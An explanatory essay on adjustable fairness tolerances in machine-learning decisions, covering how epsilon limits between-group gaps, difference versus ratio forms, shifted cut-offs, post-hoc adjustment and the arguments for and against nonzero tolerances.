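# Adjustable fairness tolerances: the ethics of letting users decide how much unfairness an algorithm may produce

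## What a fairness tolerance is and who sets it

A fairness tolerance is a number that limits how much an algorithm's results may differ between two groups of people. Many methods for building fair models let someone set this number, usually written as the Greek letter epsilon (ε), and the software then looks for the most accurate model whose gap stays within it. Suppose a bank uses a machine-learning model, a program that has learned from past loans to predict who will repay, and the model approves 50% of the men who apply and 40% of the women. At ε = 0.10, the model is acceptable as it is. At 0.05, the software has to change decisions until the approval rates differ by at most five percentage points, and at zero the rates must be equal.

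Researchers call the looser requirement approximate fairness, or ε-fairness. It goes back at least to *Fairness Through Awareness* by Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), who had in mind companies that use tracking data to decide which credit card to show a website visitor. Under their definition, two groups have parity "up to bias ε" if the chance of receiving any given outcome differs by no more than ε between a member of one group and a member of the other.

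### What the number measures

A tolerance must apply to some quantity. The simplest is the selection rate, the share of a group that receives the favourable decision, such as a loan, an interview or a college place. Equal selection rates across groups are called demographic parity. Equal opportunity, which Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), compares selection rates only among people who actually qualify. For a lender, these are the applicants who would repay the loan.

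The choice between demographic parity and equal opportunity can determine whether there is a gap at all. For example, a bank might receive loan applications from 1,000 men and 1,000 women, of whom 600 men and 480 women would repay. It approves 75% of the applicants who would repay in each group, or 450 men and 360 women, along with 50 men and 40 women who will default. It therefore approves 50% of all the men and 40% of all the women, a gap of 0.10 in demographic parity, while the gap in equal opportunity is zero.

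Hardt and colleagues criticized demographic parity for two reasons. First, a bank can satisfy it by picking good applicants from one group and careless ones from the other, as long as it approves the same percentage of each. Second, where groups differ in how often they repay, demographic parity rules out even a perfect predictor. In the example above, a bank with perfect foresight would approve 60% of men and 48% of women, which would break a tolerance of 0.10 even though the bank made no errors. A perfect predictor does satisfy equal opportunity, but checking that standard requires knowing which applicants would have repaid, and a bank seldom learns this about the people it turned away.

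Some decisions have more than two outcomes, such as when a hiring tool gives candidates one to five stars. Denis, Elie and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness guarantee in multi-class classification*, compute the gap for each outcome separately and require the largest to be within the tolerance. When there are more than two groups, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Neyman-Pearson and equal opportunity*, similarly use the largest gap between any two groups.

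Fan and colleagues also point out that exact equality can hardly be achieved in practice. A developer trains a model on a limited sample of people, and even if the model shows no gap in that sample, it will show some gap among the next applicants by chance. Their method therefore has a second setting, the allowed probability that the true gap exceeds the tolerance. In their test on credit-card data, they set ε to 0.05 and this probability to 0.1, so the method aims to guarantee a gap within five percentage points nine times out of ten.

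### Differences and ratios

There are two common ways to write the limit, which Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi set side by side in *Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020), a survey of fairness definitions. The difference form subtracts:

higher rate − lower rate ≤ ε

The ratio form compares proportions:

lower rate ≥ (1 − ε) × higher rate

With selection rates of 50% and 40%, the difference is 0.10 and the ratio is 0.80. With rates of 2% and 1%, as might happen when hundreds of people apply for a few posts, the difference is only 0.01, but the ratio is 0.50, so members of one group are half as likely to get the job. A difference tolerance of 0.05 would allow only the second case, while a ratio rule with ε at 0.20 would allow only the first.

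A little algebra shows how the forms relate. The ratio condition rearranges to "higher rate − lower rate ≤ ε × higher rate". It is the difference form with the allowance scaled down by the higher group's rate, and since no rate exceeds 100%, the ratio form is never the laxer of the two at the same ε. How much stricter it is depends on how selective the decision is. Here is what each permits when ε is 0.20:

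| Higher group's selection rate | Lowest rate permitted for the other group, difference form | Lowest rate permitted for the other group, ratio form |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 72% |
| 50% | 30% | 40% |
| 20% | 0% | 16% |
| 2% | 0% | 1.6% |

With a tolerance of 0.2, the ratio and difference forms nearly agree when approval rates are high. But once the favoured group's rate falls to 20%, the difference form lets the system reject everyone in the other group. This matters when a number set for one form is reused in the other. Denis and colleagues, for example, cite the four-fifths rule, a US hiring guideline that uses a ratio, as a precedent for tolerating an unfairness of 0.2 in a definition that subtracts one group's rate from the other's.

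Differences and ratios also diverge in measured cases. In *FairLens*, Khazaie, Radwan and Raza (2026) showed 1,505 photographs of faces to eight AI models that answer questions about images, and counted how often each model gave an answer that would disadvantage the person, such as refusing to invite a candidate to interview. One model, Qwen3-VL, gave such answers to hiring questions for 0.3% of women and 1.4% of men, a difference of only 1.1 percentage points but a ratio of 4.8 (calculated from unrounded rates). Another, Llama-3.2-Vision, gave them to healthcare questions for 46.2% of women and 58.0% of men, a difference of 11.8 points but a ratio of only 1.3. Researchers commonly treat a difference below 0.1, or 10 percentage points, as acceptable. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) adopts this convention but notes that it has no binding legal force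 in the fields it covers. Under this convention, Qwen3-VL's disparity is acceptable and Llama-3.2-Vision's is not, even though Qwen3-VL's ratio is much higher.

It would be too quick to conclude that ratios are the honest measure. For one thing, they are fragile when rates are low. The most dramatic ratio that Khazaie and colleagues report is 9.0, between Black and Asian faces on healthcare questions, and the Asian rate in it is 0.1%. With 171 photographs and six scored questions, that comes to about one adverse answer. Two instead of one would have roughly halved the ratio. (These are also models guessing from photographs. No employer or hospital made the decisions.)

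Ratios also depend on which outcome one counts. Adverse rates of 0.3% and 1.4% correspond to favourable rates of 99.7% and 98.6%, whose ratio is 0.99, which satisfies almost any tolerance. The difference is 1.1 percentage points either way. A ratio limit on selection rates is therefore strict where few people succeed and very loose where nearly everyone does, even if one group is refused several times as often as another.

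Fairness measures also differ in whether they account for which group is disadvantaged. Makhlouf and colleagues observe that the difference form uses the absolute size of the gap, so the result is the same whichever group loses out. Their ratio form puts the protected group's rate in the numerator, so it detects a disadvantage to that group but not to the other. *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons* (2021) always divides the lowest rate by the highest, which removes the asymmetry and works for any number of groups. Even then, somebody has to check what a "positive" prediction means, because a lending model that predicts default gives positive predictions to the people it will turn away.

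This means that "our tolerance is 0.05" is incomplete until its author specifies the measure, the form and the outcome, but it doesn't make any one form correct.

### The four parties

Four parties have a stake in a fairness tolerance. The developer builds the control and usually chooses the fairness measure, the form of the tolerance and the range of available values. The user is the person or organisation that sets the value, such as a bank, an employer, a court administration or sometimes the developer itself. The regulator may limit what the user can choose. The affected people are the applicants, borrowers or defendants the system makes decisions about. They usually neither set the tolerance nor see it, and a woman whose loan application fails has no ordinary way to find out that a tolerance existed, though she still bears the consequences. Makhlouf and colleagues note that an unfair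 lending system may refuse a deserving applicant or charge so high a rate that default becomes likely.

Technical papers differ on who should be in charge, often in passing. Denis and colleagues leave it to the user, who may adjust the constraint "if relevant or needed". Dwork and colleagues start from distrust of the company that wants the classification. They hand the task of classifying to a separate, trusted holder of the data, and they expect a regulator or a civil rights organisation to supply the most important ingredient of their method, a public measure of which individuals count as similar. (That measure is a different thing from ε, but the instinct about who should control fairness settings is plain enough.)

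Fan and colleagues' method takes two main numbers. The bank sets the first, a cap on the share of future defaulters it approves by mistake, according to how much risk it will accept. The second is the fairness tolerance, which Fan and colleagues say is determined by regulation or social norms.

Their experiment shows why the split might matter. They used records of 30,000 credit-card holders in Taiwan and measured the gap between men and women in how often the model wrongly flagged reliable payers as likely defaulters. An ordinary model had an average gap of 0.017 but missed 63% of the defaulters. When the researchers capped the share of missed defaulters at 10% and set no fairness limit, the average gap rose to 0.050, and it exceeded 0.05 in 46% of 1,000 repetitions. Adding a fairness tolerance of 0.05 brought the average down to about 0.02. A business decision about risk had widened the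 gap without anyone intending to treat women and men differently, and it took a separate constraint to narrow it. If the bank controls both limits, it can loosen the fairness tolerance whenever the cap on missed defaulters becomes expensive. The researchers chose the 0.05 tolerance as an illustration; it did not come from a bank or a regulator.

### The ethical question

Two of these papers go further and briefly describe user control as a moral problem as well as a convenience. Denis and colleagues write that the freedom to adjust the constraint has a drawback, since the result is less fair than the exactly fair one, and that the chosen level "has no convincing interpretation". They then turn to the mathematics without pursuing the point. Fan and colleagues, in a supplement on choosing their parameters, concede that adjustable tolerances may lead to less equitable outcomes and say that practitioners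 need guidance.

If "fair" means a gap of zero, a wider gap is less fair by definition. Whether it is also a moral loss depends on whether people were owed a gap of zero on that particular measure, which is open to doubt for demographic parity. Dwork and colleagues describe a firm that selects unqualified members of a minority at the same rate as everyone else, so that it can "justify" turning the group away later. The firm's conduct is disgraceful even though its gap is zero. It is harder to deny that a wider gap in equal opportunity is a moral loss, because a tolerance of 0.05 there lets a bank refuse up to 50 more out of 1,000 women who would have repaid than out of 1,000 such men.

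The arithmetical meaning of ε is clear from the previous sentence, but there is still no reason to choose 50 women rather than 20 or 80. In *Fair Enough?*, Regoli, Castelnovo and colleagues (2023) count this "threshold problem" among ten open points that society has to settle before a demand for fair algorithms means much. They are data scientists at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, writing in a personal capacity, so the complaint comes from the kind of people who would set the tolerance, and they would apparently prefer not to make up the answer themselves.

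For the bank's risk limit, Fan and colleagues cite the share of US credit-card borrowers who are behind on their payments, which has ranged from 1.5% to 6.8% over recent decades. A lender can use those figures to set its limit. For the fairness tolerance, they cite the four-fifths rule and the observation that about 20% is commonly accepted in various fields. Unlike the risk limit, which is based on losses the bank can count, the tolerance is so far based mostly on custom.

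## How the setting changes decisions

A model estimates each applicant's probability of success, and a rule turns that probability into an approval or a refusal. If a wrong approval is as bad as a wrong refusal, approving everyone above 0.5 minimizes expected errors. A fairness tolerance changes this rule.

Suppose twenty people apply for work at a firm, ten from group A and ten from group B, and a model estimates their chances of doing the job well:

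- Group A: 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7, 0.7, 0.65, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1
- Group B: 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.45, 0.4, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1

A cut-off of 0.5 selects six people from A and three from B, a gap of 0.3 in demographic parity. The firm can expect 14.9 of its 20 decisions to be correct. (Selecting someone with a probability of 0.9 counts as 0.9 of a correct decision, and rejecting someone with 0.3 counts as 0.7.)

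### From one cut-off to two

When the firm sets a tolerance, the software has to solve a constrained problem:

minimise the share of wrong decisions, subject to |selection rate of A − selection rate of B| ≤ ε

The usual technique is to move the constraint into the quantity to minimise and charge a price for the gap. Since A has the higher rate here, the new quantity, which mathematicians call the Lagrangian, is

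share of wrong decisions + λ × (selection rate of A − selection rate of B − ε)

The software counts one unit of gap as much as λ errors. At λ = 0 the gap is ignored and the ordinary cut-off applies. The software raises λ until the gap is within ε.

Once λ has a value, the software can treat each applicant separately. Selecting a person with probability p instead of rejecting them changes the expected number of errors by (1 − p) − p, or 1 − 2p. With N applicants in all, the share of wrong decisions therefore changes by (1 − 2p)/N. If the person belongs to group A, which has n(A) members, selecting them also widens the gap by 1/n(A), at a charge of λ/n(A). Selection is worthwhile only when the two terms add up to less than zero, which rearranges to the first line below. For group B the charge becomes a credit:

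- Group A: select if p > 1/2 + λN/2n(A)
- Group B: select if p > 1/2 − λN/2n(B)

The constraint therefore raises the cut-off for one group and lowers it for the other. Denis and colleagues derive this rule for decisions with two outcomes, and *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity* (2024) gives an equivalent formula in which a single number moves both cut-offs. Separate cut-offs also arise under fairness measures other than demographic parity. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (2024) obtains them for three common measures and shows that reducing the gap between groups requires shifting them.

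The formula moves the smaller group's cut-off further. If 80 applicants come from A and 20 from B, B's cut-off moves four times as far as A's, because selecting one more applicant changes B's selection rate by 5 percentage points and A's by 1.25.

It also matters whether the user sets ε or λ. If a developer fixes λ in advance, the term λ × ε is a constant, so changing ε doesn't affect the result. Song, Kalluri and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Learning Controllable Fair Representations* that several earlier methods worked like this, so anyone who wanted a particular limit had to try different values of λ until the result satisfied it. Their method accepts a limit directly, and they describe it as interpretable by non-experts. That description seems generous, since the limit applies to "mutual information", a measure of how much the processed data reveal about a person's group.

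### One applicant at a time

With equal groups, the two cut-offs in the hiring example are 0.5 + λ and 0.5 − λ. To bring the gap from 0.3 to 0.2, the software must select one more person from B or reject one from A. Selecting B's applicant at 0.45 reduces accuracy the least. Selecting this applicant has a 45% chance of being right, while rejecting them had a 55% chance, so the change lowers the expected number of correct decisions by 0.10. Rejecting A's applicant at 0.65 would have lowered it by 0.30.

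| Tolerance | Change from the row above | Selected from A and B | Cut-offs for A and B | Expected correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | – | 6 and 3 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 14.9 |
| 0.2 | Select B's 0.45 | 6 and 4 | 0.55 and 0.45 | 14.8 |
| 0.1 | Select B's 0.40 | 6 and 5 | 0.60 and 0.40 | 14.6 |
| 0 | Reject A's 0.65 | 5 and 5 | just above 0.65 and just below 0.35 | 14.3 |

(An applicant exactly at the cut-off gets the job.)

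The loss added at each step rises from 0.10 to 0.20 to 0.30 because the software starts with the changes that add the least loss. Closing the first third of the gap causes only a sixth of the total loss.

Each row also changes the outcome for exactly one person. The applicant from B with a 40% chance of doing the job well gets a job at a tolerance of 0.1 but not at 0.2, with the same application. At the last step, someone from A with a 65% chance loses a job, while two people from B with chances of 45% and 40% keep theirs. If the probabilities are right, the applicant from A has a reasonable complaint. But if the model learned from years of biased appraisals and underrates everyone in B, the shifted cut-offs may be correcting a mistake. The optimisation can't distinguish these two situations because it takes the probabilities as given.

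The firm in this example can hire as many people as it likes. If it had exactly nine posts, it could narrow the gap only by swapping candidates. The first swap would give the job of group A's 0.65 candidate to group B's 0.45 candidate. The gap would fall from 0.3 to 0.1, the firm would lose 0.40, and two people's outcomes would change instead of one.

Whether the worse-off group gains anything depends on what else the user has fixed. Fan and colleagues give a small mathematical example in which a lender may approve no more than 10% of future defaulters. With one cut-off for everybody, it wrongly refuses 7% of reliable payers in the first group and 32% in the second. An equal-opportunity tolerance of 0.10 limits that gap to 10 percentage points. Error rates calculated from the paper's cut-offs show that wrongful refusals then rise to 21% in the first group and fall by less than half a percentage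 point in the second. The cap on defaulters leaves the lender little room to approve more people from the second group, so nearly all of the narrowing comes from wrongly refusing more people in the first.

### Why a limit turns into a target

Denis and colleagues prove that only two outcomes are possible when software finds the most accurate classifier within a tolerance. Either the ordinary classifier already met the tolerance and nothing changes, or the new classifier has a gap of exactly ε. (The proof assumes that scores vary continuously. In a group of ten, the gap can only move in steps of 0.1.)

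This happens because, as the table shows, every reduction in the gap lowers accuracy. A classifier with a gap below the tolerance could therefore always become more accurate by letting the gap widen. For the same reason, a driver who cares only about arriving early will drive at exactly the speed limit.

In everyday speech, a tolerance is the worst result someone will accept while hoping for better. A machinist working to a tolerance of a tenth of a millimetre expects most parts to be closer than that. But if the gap would otherwise be larger than 0.2, a firm that enters 0.2 will get a gap of 0.2, even if it believes it has only ruled out bad cases. In the hiring example, lowering the setting further to 0.1 would reduce accuracy from 74% to 73%. Many firms might gladly accept that if asked, but the software isn't built to offer them the choice.

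### Changing the setting after training

A new tolerance changes the cut-offs but not the probabilities, so a developer who keeps the probabilities can change the tolerance without retraining the model. Sakata and Fukuchi (2026) call this post-hoc controllability in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*. By their definition, a change must take no more computation than running the model once.

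*Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng, 2022) introduces one such method, FairBayes. In Sakata and Fukuchi's description, the developer first trains a model to estimate probabilities, without using the tolerance. The software then applies the ordinary cut-offs to a separate set of people and measures the gap. If the gap is within the tolerance, the software keeps those cut-offs. If not, it searches for the smallest shift that brings the gap within the tolerance, halving the range of candidates each time.

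Sakata and Fukuchi timed this on four datasets, and a new setting took between 0.006 and 0.05 seconds. They compared it with two methods that build the trade-off into training and so must retrain for every change. Retraining took from 55 seconds on criminal defendants' records to 76 minutes on celebrity photographs.

However, adjusting the cut-offs after training can waste accuracy, and Sakata and Fukuchi's method tries to avoid this by changing how the model trains. They prove that loosening the tolerance from zero recovers |2p − 1| in accuracy for each person whose decision changes. For the applicants at 0.65, 0.40 and 0.45, this gives 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, as before. Changing the decisions for people nearest the zero-tolerance cut-offs recovers the most accuracy, so the training procedure pushes scores towards those cut-offs. On a summary measure of the whole trade-off curve, the method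 beat FairBayes on all four datasets and FairBiNN, one of the retraining methods, on two. As a side effect, the first step away from exact parity increases accuracy more.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *You Only Debias Once*, take another route. They object that post-processing methods may need to know each person's group at the moment of decision. Instead of moving cut-offs, they train two complete sets of a neural network's weights, the numbers that determine its output. One set favours accuracy and the other favours fairness, and the user mixes them:

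weights in use = (1 − α) × accuracy weights + α × fairness weights

During training, the software repeatedly draws α at random, so that every point on the line between the two sets becomes a usable model. Afterwards the user picks a point. Han and colleagues report that covering 100 settings on one employment dataset takes 3.53 seconds with their method, against 425 seconds for training 100 separate models. But their timing table lists 3.53 seconds for a single ordinary model and 4.25 for theirs, so they probably swapped the two figures, and the true comparison would be about 4 seconds against 353. Either way, their method is roughly a hundred times faster.

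Their α is a mixing proportion rather than a fairness tolerance, so a user who chooses α = 0.5 has to measure the gap to find out how large it is. In a case study on the celebrity photographs, where the model predicts whether a person is attractive, raising α lowers women's scores and raises men's. Han and colleagues present this as a way to explain fairness at the individual level. It also shows that the score for a single photograph depends on the α somebody has chosen.

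Changing the setting by retraining is a small project, because somebody has to ask for the run and it produces a new model that colleagues can test. A change that takes a twentieth of a second can be made as casually as adjusting a thermostat. The firm could use 0.1 one week and 0.2 the next, so whether B's applicant at 0.40 got the job would depend on the week. Han and colleagues want the trade-off to vary between regions and even with what is at stake for different individuals, which would make such differences routine.

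Quick adjustment also has the benefit that a firm can work out the results of a hundred tolerances before it chooses one. It can then hardly claim that it had no practical way of knowing what it would have had to give up for a smaller gap. The contrast with the past is greatest for large models, and is smaller overall than the timings suggest. Retraining a modest model of the kind that scores defendants takes about a minute, so retraining time can never have been much of a safeguard there.

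Sakata and Fukuchi say that "administrators" should be able to adjust the balance according to "their operational needs". In their impact statement, they write that the work has many potential consequences for society, none of which needs highlighting. This wording is common in papers, but it is odd for a control that determines which applicants are selected.

### The gap set and the gap delivered

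In the hiring example so far, the model's probabilities and the measured gap were assumed to be exact. In practice, developers have only a sample, so software set to produce a gap exactly at the limit will often exceed it.

Fan and colleagues used a simulation to measure how often classifiers exceed the tolerance. They generated 4,000 artificial cases, trained several classifiers on them, estimated the true gap in equal opportunity on a test set a hundred times as large, and repeated this 1,000 times. One classifier was a cost-sensitive baseline, which gives fixed weights to errors and to the gap instead of setting limits. To give the baseline a fair chance, the researchers chose weights with which it met the limits on a separate set of 20,000 cases. Its average gap was close to the tolerance, between 0.084 and 0.109 when the tolerance was 0.10. Yet across the settings they tried, it exceeded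 the tolerance in 33% to 75% of the runs, compared with a target of 5%.

The simpler of Fan and colleagues' own two methods exceeded the tolerance in only 3% to 5% of runs, because it kept the average gap about 0.05 below the tolerance, whether that was 0.10, 0.15 or 0.20. This margin also led it to reject more qualified cases. At the strictest setting it wrongly rejected 65% of them, against 40% for the baseline, although part of the difference comes from a second limit, on the other type of error, which the baseline also exceeded much of the time. FairBayes exceeded the tolerance in fewer than 1% of runs, and its average gap was only 0.08 when the tolerance was 0.20. It has no means of controlling the second limit and almost always exceeded it. The same tolerance of 0.10 can therefore produce an average gap of 0.05 with one method and 0.11 with another.

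Methods that build the tolerance into training also have difficulty using the gap directly. Training changes a model's weights in small steps, each in the direction that improves the objective. The gap gives no such direction because it is calculated from yes-or-no decisions, so it stays the same as scores shift and jumps when someone crosses the cut-off. Developers therefore replace it with a smoother quantity that is meant to rise and fall with it. *Fairness Constraints* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2015) used such a substitute and reported "fine-grained control on the degree of fairness", often with a small loss of accuracy.

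Their stand-in amounts to comparing the groups' average scores, where a score above zero means selection. It can miss large gaps in selection rates. Suppose four people in one group score 1, 1, 1 and −3, and four in another score −1, −1, −1 and 3. Both averages are zero, so the stand-in indicates perfect fairness, but the model selects 75% of the first group and 25% of the second. Adding 2 to everyone's score leaves the stand-in at zero but changes the selection rates to 75% and 100%, which puts the second group ahead.

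Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, proved that the stand-in ignores such shifts. They then tested the tolerance in practice by training classifiers on 1,000 records from Adult, a standard dataset for predicting income, and varying both the tolerance and the complexity of the model. For simple models, a lower tolerance reduced the true gap. For complex models, the tolerance had no influence and the true gap stayed high, so a user could not have reduced it by changing the setting. A complex model is flexible enough to satisfy the stand-in by giving a few people extreme scores, which barely affects who gets selected.

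Lohaus and colleagues also examined a method with a formal guarantee. On their illustrative data, no classifier satisfied its constraints unless the symmetric tolerance was above 1.13, which is more than the largest possible gap between two selection rates, 1. Their remedy varies the strength of the fairness term, from strongly favouring one group to strongly favouring the other, and measures the actual gap to find a neutral point in between.

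These results are from 2020, and researchers have since built better stand-ins. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, traced much of the discrepancy to people whose scores lie far from the cut-off, who make up more than 5% of the cases in Adult and in the defendants' records. They squeeze every score into the range 0 to 1, so that an extreme score counts for little more than an ordinary one, and prove an upper bound on the resulting gap in the data. The training in *You Only Debias Once* likewise uses average predictions between 0 and 1. Maheshwari and Perrot (2022), in *FairGrad*, keep the original fairness measure and use it after each training step to set the weight of each group's errors in the next.

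Better stand-ins do not solve the sampling problem, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge. Maheshwari and Perrot warn that when a group has only a few members in the sample, their method may produce a model that is fair on its training data but unfair to new people. The gap the model actually produces is therefore least certain for the smallest groups.

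## Why designers want an adjustable tolerance

A designer could fix every tolerance at zero. Researchers give six main reasons for letting users choose another value, and there is a serious objection to each. Some of the reasons support only a small, fixed tolerance, while others support letting users adjust it.

### Exact parity and finite samples

As Fan and colleagues pointed out, exact parity in one sample seldom carries over exactly to new people. Wang, Zhang and Wong (2026), in *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity*, measured how much of the gap between groups remained in a model that predicts income, using survey records of 207,019 adults in California. Because the model predicts an amount rather than a yes or no, they compared people at the same rank in each group, such as the median white adult with the median non-white adult. They set the tolerance to zero and had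 the software learn an adjustment from one sample. In a second sample, the adjustment removed more than 90% of the gap, but not all. When they compared white, Black and Asian adults, 29% of the largest gap remained.

Sampling error can justify a tolerance only about as large as the gaps it produces. If a system's true selection rate is 50% for both of two groups, and each group has n members, the measured gap will stay below 1.96 × √(0.5/n) about 95% of the time. That is 14 percentage points for groups of 100, 4.4 for groups of 1,000 and 0.4 for groups of 100,000. A large bank therefore can't use sampling error to justify a tolerance of 5 percentage points (0.05). Users would also have little to decide if tolerances were set this way, since the size of the groups mostly determines the allowance.

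More data would shrink the allowance further, but in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, Cooper and Abrams (2021) object to the common recommendation to collect extra data only about disadvantaged groups. The authorities often already watch these groups more closely than others.

### Meeting several measures at once

A lender might want three things to be equal across groups: the share of good payers it refuses, the share of future defaulters it approves, and the share of approved applicants who repay. Alexandra Chouldechova and, separately, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved that this is impossible unless the groups repay at the same rate or the lender predicts perfectly. The reason is an identity that holds within each group:

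share of defaulters approved = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − r)

Here p is the share of applicants who would repay, v is the share of approved applicants who repay, and r is the share of good payers who are refused. If v and r are the same for both groups but p differs, the left-hand side must differ too.

A small tolerance can get around this. Suppose 500 of 1,000 applicants in group A would repay, and 400 of 1,000 in group B. The table compares a lender that exactly equalizes two of the measures with another that lets all three differ a little.

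| | A, two measures equal | B, two measures equal | A, all three close | B, all three close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good payers refused | 40% | 40% | 42% | 38% |
| Approved applicants who repay | 70% | 70% | 72% | 68% |
| Defaulters approved | 25.7% | 17.1% | 22.6% | 19.5% |

The first lender has a gap of 8.6 points on the third measure. The second has no gap above about four points, so it meets a tolerance of 0.05 on all three.

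*The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2022) tested how often real data leave this kind of room. The study used 32 combinations of a prediction task and a grouping, such as loan default by sex, from five datasets. For each combination, a program searched for a way to select people that kept all three gaps within a small margin without making the selections less reliable. In 29 of the 32, it found one for at least some number of people selected. One of the failures was a task about German exams in Ukraine, where 27% of rural students and 9% of urban students had the outcome being predicted. The program succeeded on a task about commuting times, even though rates differed between racial groups by up to 21 points, because those rates were closer to 50%. As a rough guide, a margin of five points was enough when the groups' rates differed by up to 10 points, and sometimes when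 they differed by up to 20.

They also derived a formula for a related trio, in which overall accuracy replaces the share of approved applicants who repay. If the groups' underlying rates differ by d, a tolerance of γ permits this fraction of all possible pairs of error rates:

4γ/d − 4γ²/d²

When d is 0.20, a tolerance of 0.01 permits 19% of the pairs and a tolerance of 0.05 permits 75%. (The formula counts pairs of error rates that no lender would want along with the useful ones.)

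The experiments show that a suitable selection exists, but not that a lender could find it. The program had access to everyone's actual outcome, so the "model" may be only a list of names picked with hindsight. Bell and colleagues leave the search for usable models to later research and point to one algorithm that attempts it. They also show that dividing people more finely, for example by race and sex together, generally widens the differences in underlying rates and leaves fewer suitable selections. Still, this may be the most attractive argument for a tolerance above zero, because it loosens the limit on one fairness measure to improve fairness on another, rather than to improve accuracy.

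### The price of the last few points

As in the hiring example, removing the last part of a gap usually reduces accuracy the most. Wang and colleagues found this pattern when they simulated predictions for 2,000 artificial people 50 times. A tolerance of half the original gap removed almost half of the gap among new people but increased the squared error about a quarter as much as exact parity did.

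That quarter comes from the way they measure error. Their method shrinks the difference at every rank by the same factor, and the added error grows with the square of the amount removed. Removing half the gap therefore adds (1/2)², or a quarter, of the error that removing all of it would add, whatever the data, apart from sampling noise. Removing the first tenth of the gap adds 1% of that total, and removing the last tenth adds 19%. In their one test on yes-or-no decisions, accuracy fell more evenly. Removing 35% of the gap between the groups' scores lowered accuracy by 2.1 points, and removing 83% lowered it by 6.5.

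The shape of the curve doesn't show whether the total loss of accuracy is large enough to worry about. On the California data, near-parity between white and non-white adults reduced the share of variation in income that the model explained from 58.2% to 57.4%. Stopping half-way would have avoided about half a percentage point of that loss, but left the two groups' predicted incomes about 10% apart at a typical rank, compared with about 20% originally. It is hard to see why anyone would accept that gap for so little accuracy. But in a simulation with three groups whose true averages were far apart, exact parity more than tripled the error. Users need to measure the loss of accuracy on their own data before they use it to justify tolerating unfairness.

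Diminishing returns also mean that the first reductions in the gap require little sacrifice. A user who cites them to avoid closing the last tenth of the gap therefore has no similar excuse for leaving the first tenth in place.

### Equality by making people worse off

Suppose a hospital's software detects 90% of cancers in men and 80% in women, and nobody knows how to improve its results for women. The software can reach exact parity only by missing more cancers in men, which philosophers call levelling down. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that many fairness methods level down, either by making every group worse off or by bringing the better-off groups down to the level of the worst-off. They call the underlying attitude "strict egalitarianism by default", because methods that measure only how results are distributed can only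 redistribute them. They also find that researchers in the field don't do the measurement and reporting needed to justify levelling down in practice.

A tolerance of 0.05 would limit the damage, because the hospital's software would have to fall only to 85% for men. But women gain nothing from that drop either, and any objection to lowering the men's figure by a further five points also applies to the first five. A tolerance restricts only the gap between two groups, so software can meet it by improving results for the worse-served group or by worsening them for the other.

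An algorithm can sometimes narrow a gap between groups without levelling down. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) describes an earlier mortgage experiment in which software reduced the gap in approval rates between Black and other applicants from 17.4 to 1.5 percentage points. Approvals of Black applicants rose from 4,722 to 12,494, and approvals of everyone else rose by 6%, but the average loan shrank by 36%.

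A better remedy for levelling down is to limit how badly the worst-off group may fare. *Minimax Group Fairness* (2020) tries this on data from COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. With no limit, the model wrongly flagged about 37% of the people in the worst-treated group who did not reoffend. Lowering the limit on this rate gradually raised the overall error rate. At a limit of zero, which a model can meet by flagging nobody, the overall error rate was 44%. The user still chooses a limit between these extremes, such as 5%, but the software can't meet it by wrongly flagging more people in the other groups.

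Cooper and Abrams have a deeper objection to both zero and small tolerances. Fairness sometimes requires unequal treatment, as when a university gives extra weight to applicants from groups it used to exclude. A limit on the absolute size of the gap restricts that kind of correction as much as it restricts discrimination.

### Different fields and different countries

Han and colleagues support settings that vary with the stakes and with local law. They cite a survey in which people put accuracy ahead of fairness when the stakes were high. They give cancer prediction as an example, since insisting on fairness there could mean missing more cancers. They also suggest that people may expect more fairness from the labour market in Germany than in North America.

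Both examples give weaker support for an adjustable tolerance than they seem to. In cancer screening, an obvious fairness measure is the difference between groups in the share of cancers missed. A tolerance of 0.05 would let the software miss up to 50 more cancers per 1,000 patients with the disease in one group than in another. High stakes make levelling down worse, but they also make each increase in the tolerance more serious.

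Because countries differ, a firm that operates in 30 of them needs 30 settings, but it could train a separate model for each. This is quick unless the models are large. If each country's law sets the value, the firm has no choice to make. Instant adjustment matters more for Han and colleagues' other proposal, to vary the trade-off between individuals, which is harder to defend to the person who gets the looser setting. Bell and colleagues think a gap of 2%, 5% or even 10% may be acceptable depending on the context, but they want developers to fix the level in advance after consulting stakeholders and experts in the field.

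### Putting the choice in writing

A model built without a stated tolerance still produces some gap between groups, which its developer has accepted without saying so. Writing the tolerance down as a number lets other people ask why it isn't lower.

Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, propose that agencies use a tolerance in risk prediction. An agency would first decide how bad it is to miss a dangerous person compared with flagging a harmless one. The software would then minimize total errors, weighted by how bad each kind is, while keeping the difference between groups' rates of missed cases within a small tolerance. They say this makes solutions easier to find than requiring exact parity, can improve accuracy, and makes the ethical choice about errors explicit.

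Wu and colleagues make explicit how much worse one kind of error is than another, but this number is separate from the tolerance. They give reasons for it, for example that missing a cancer is more than ten times as bad as a false alarm. They offer a tolerance of 5% only as an illustration, without a reason, and apply it to the predicted rate of reoffending, although the rest of their proposal limits missed cases.

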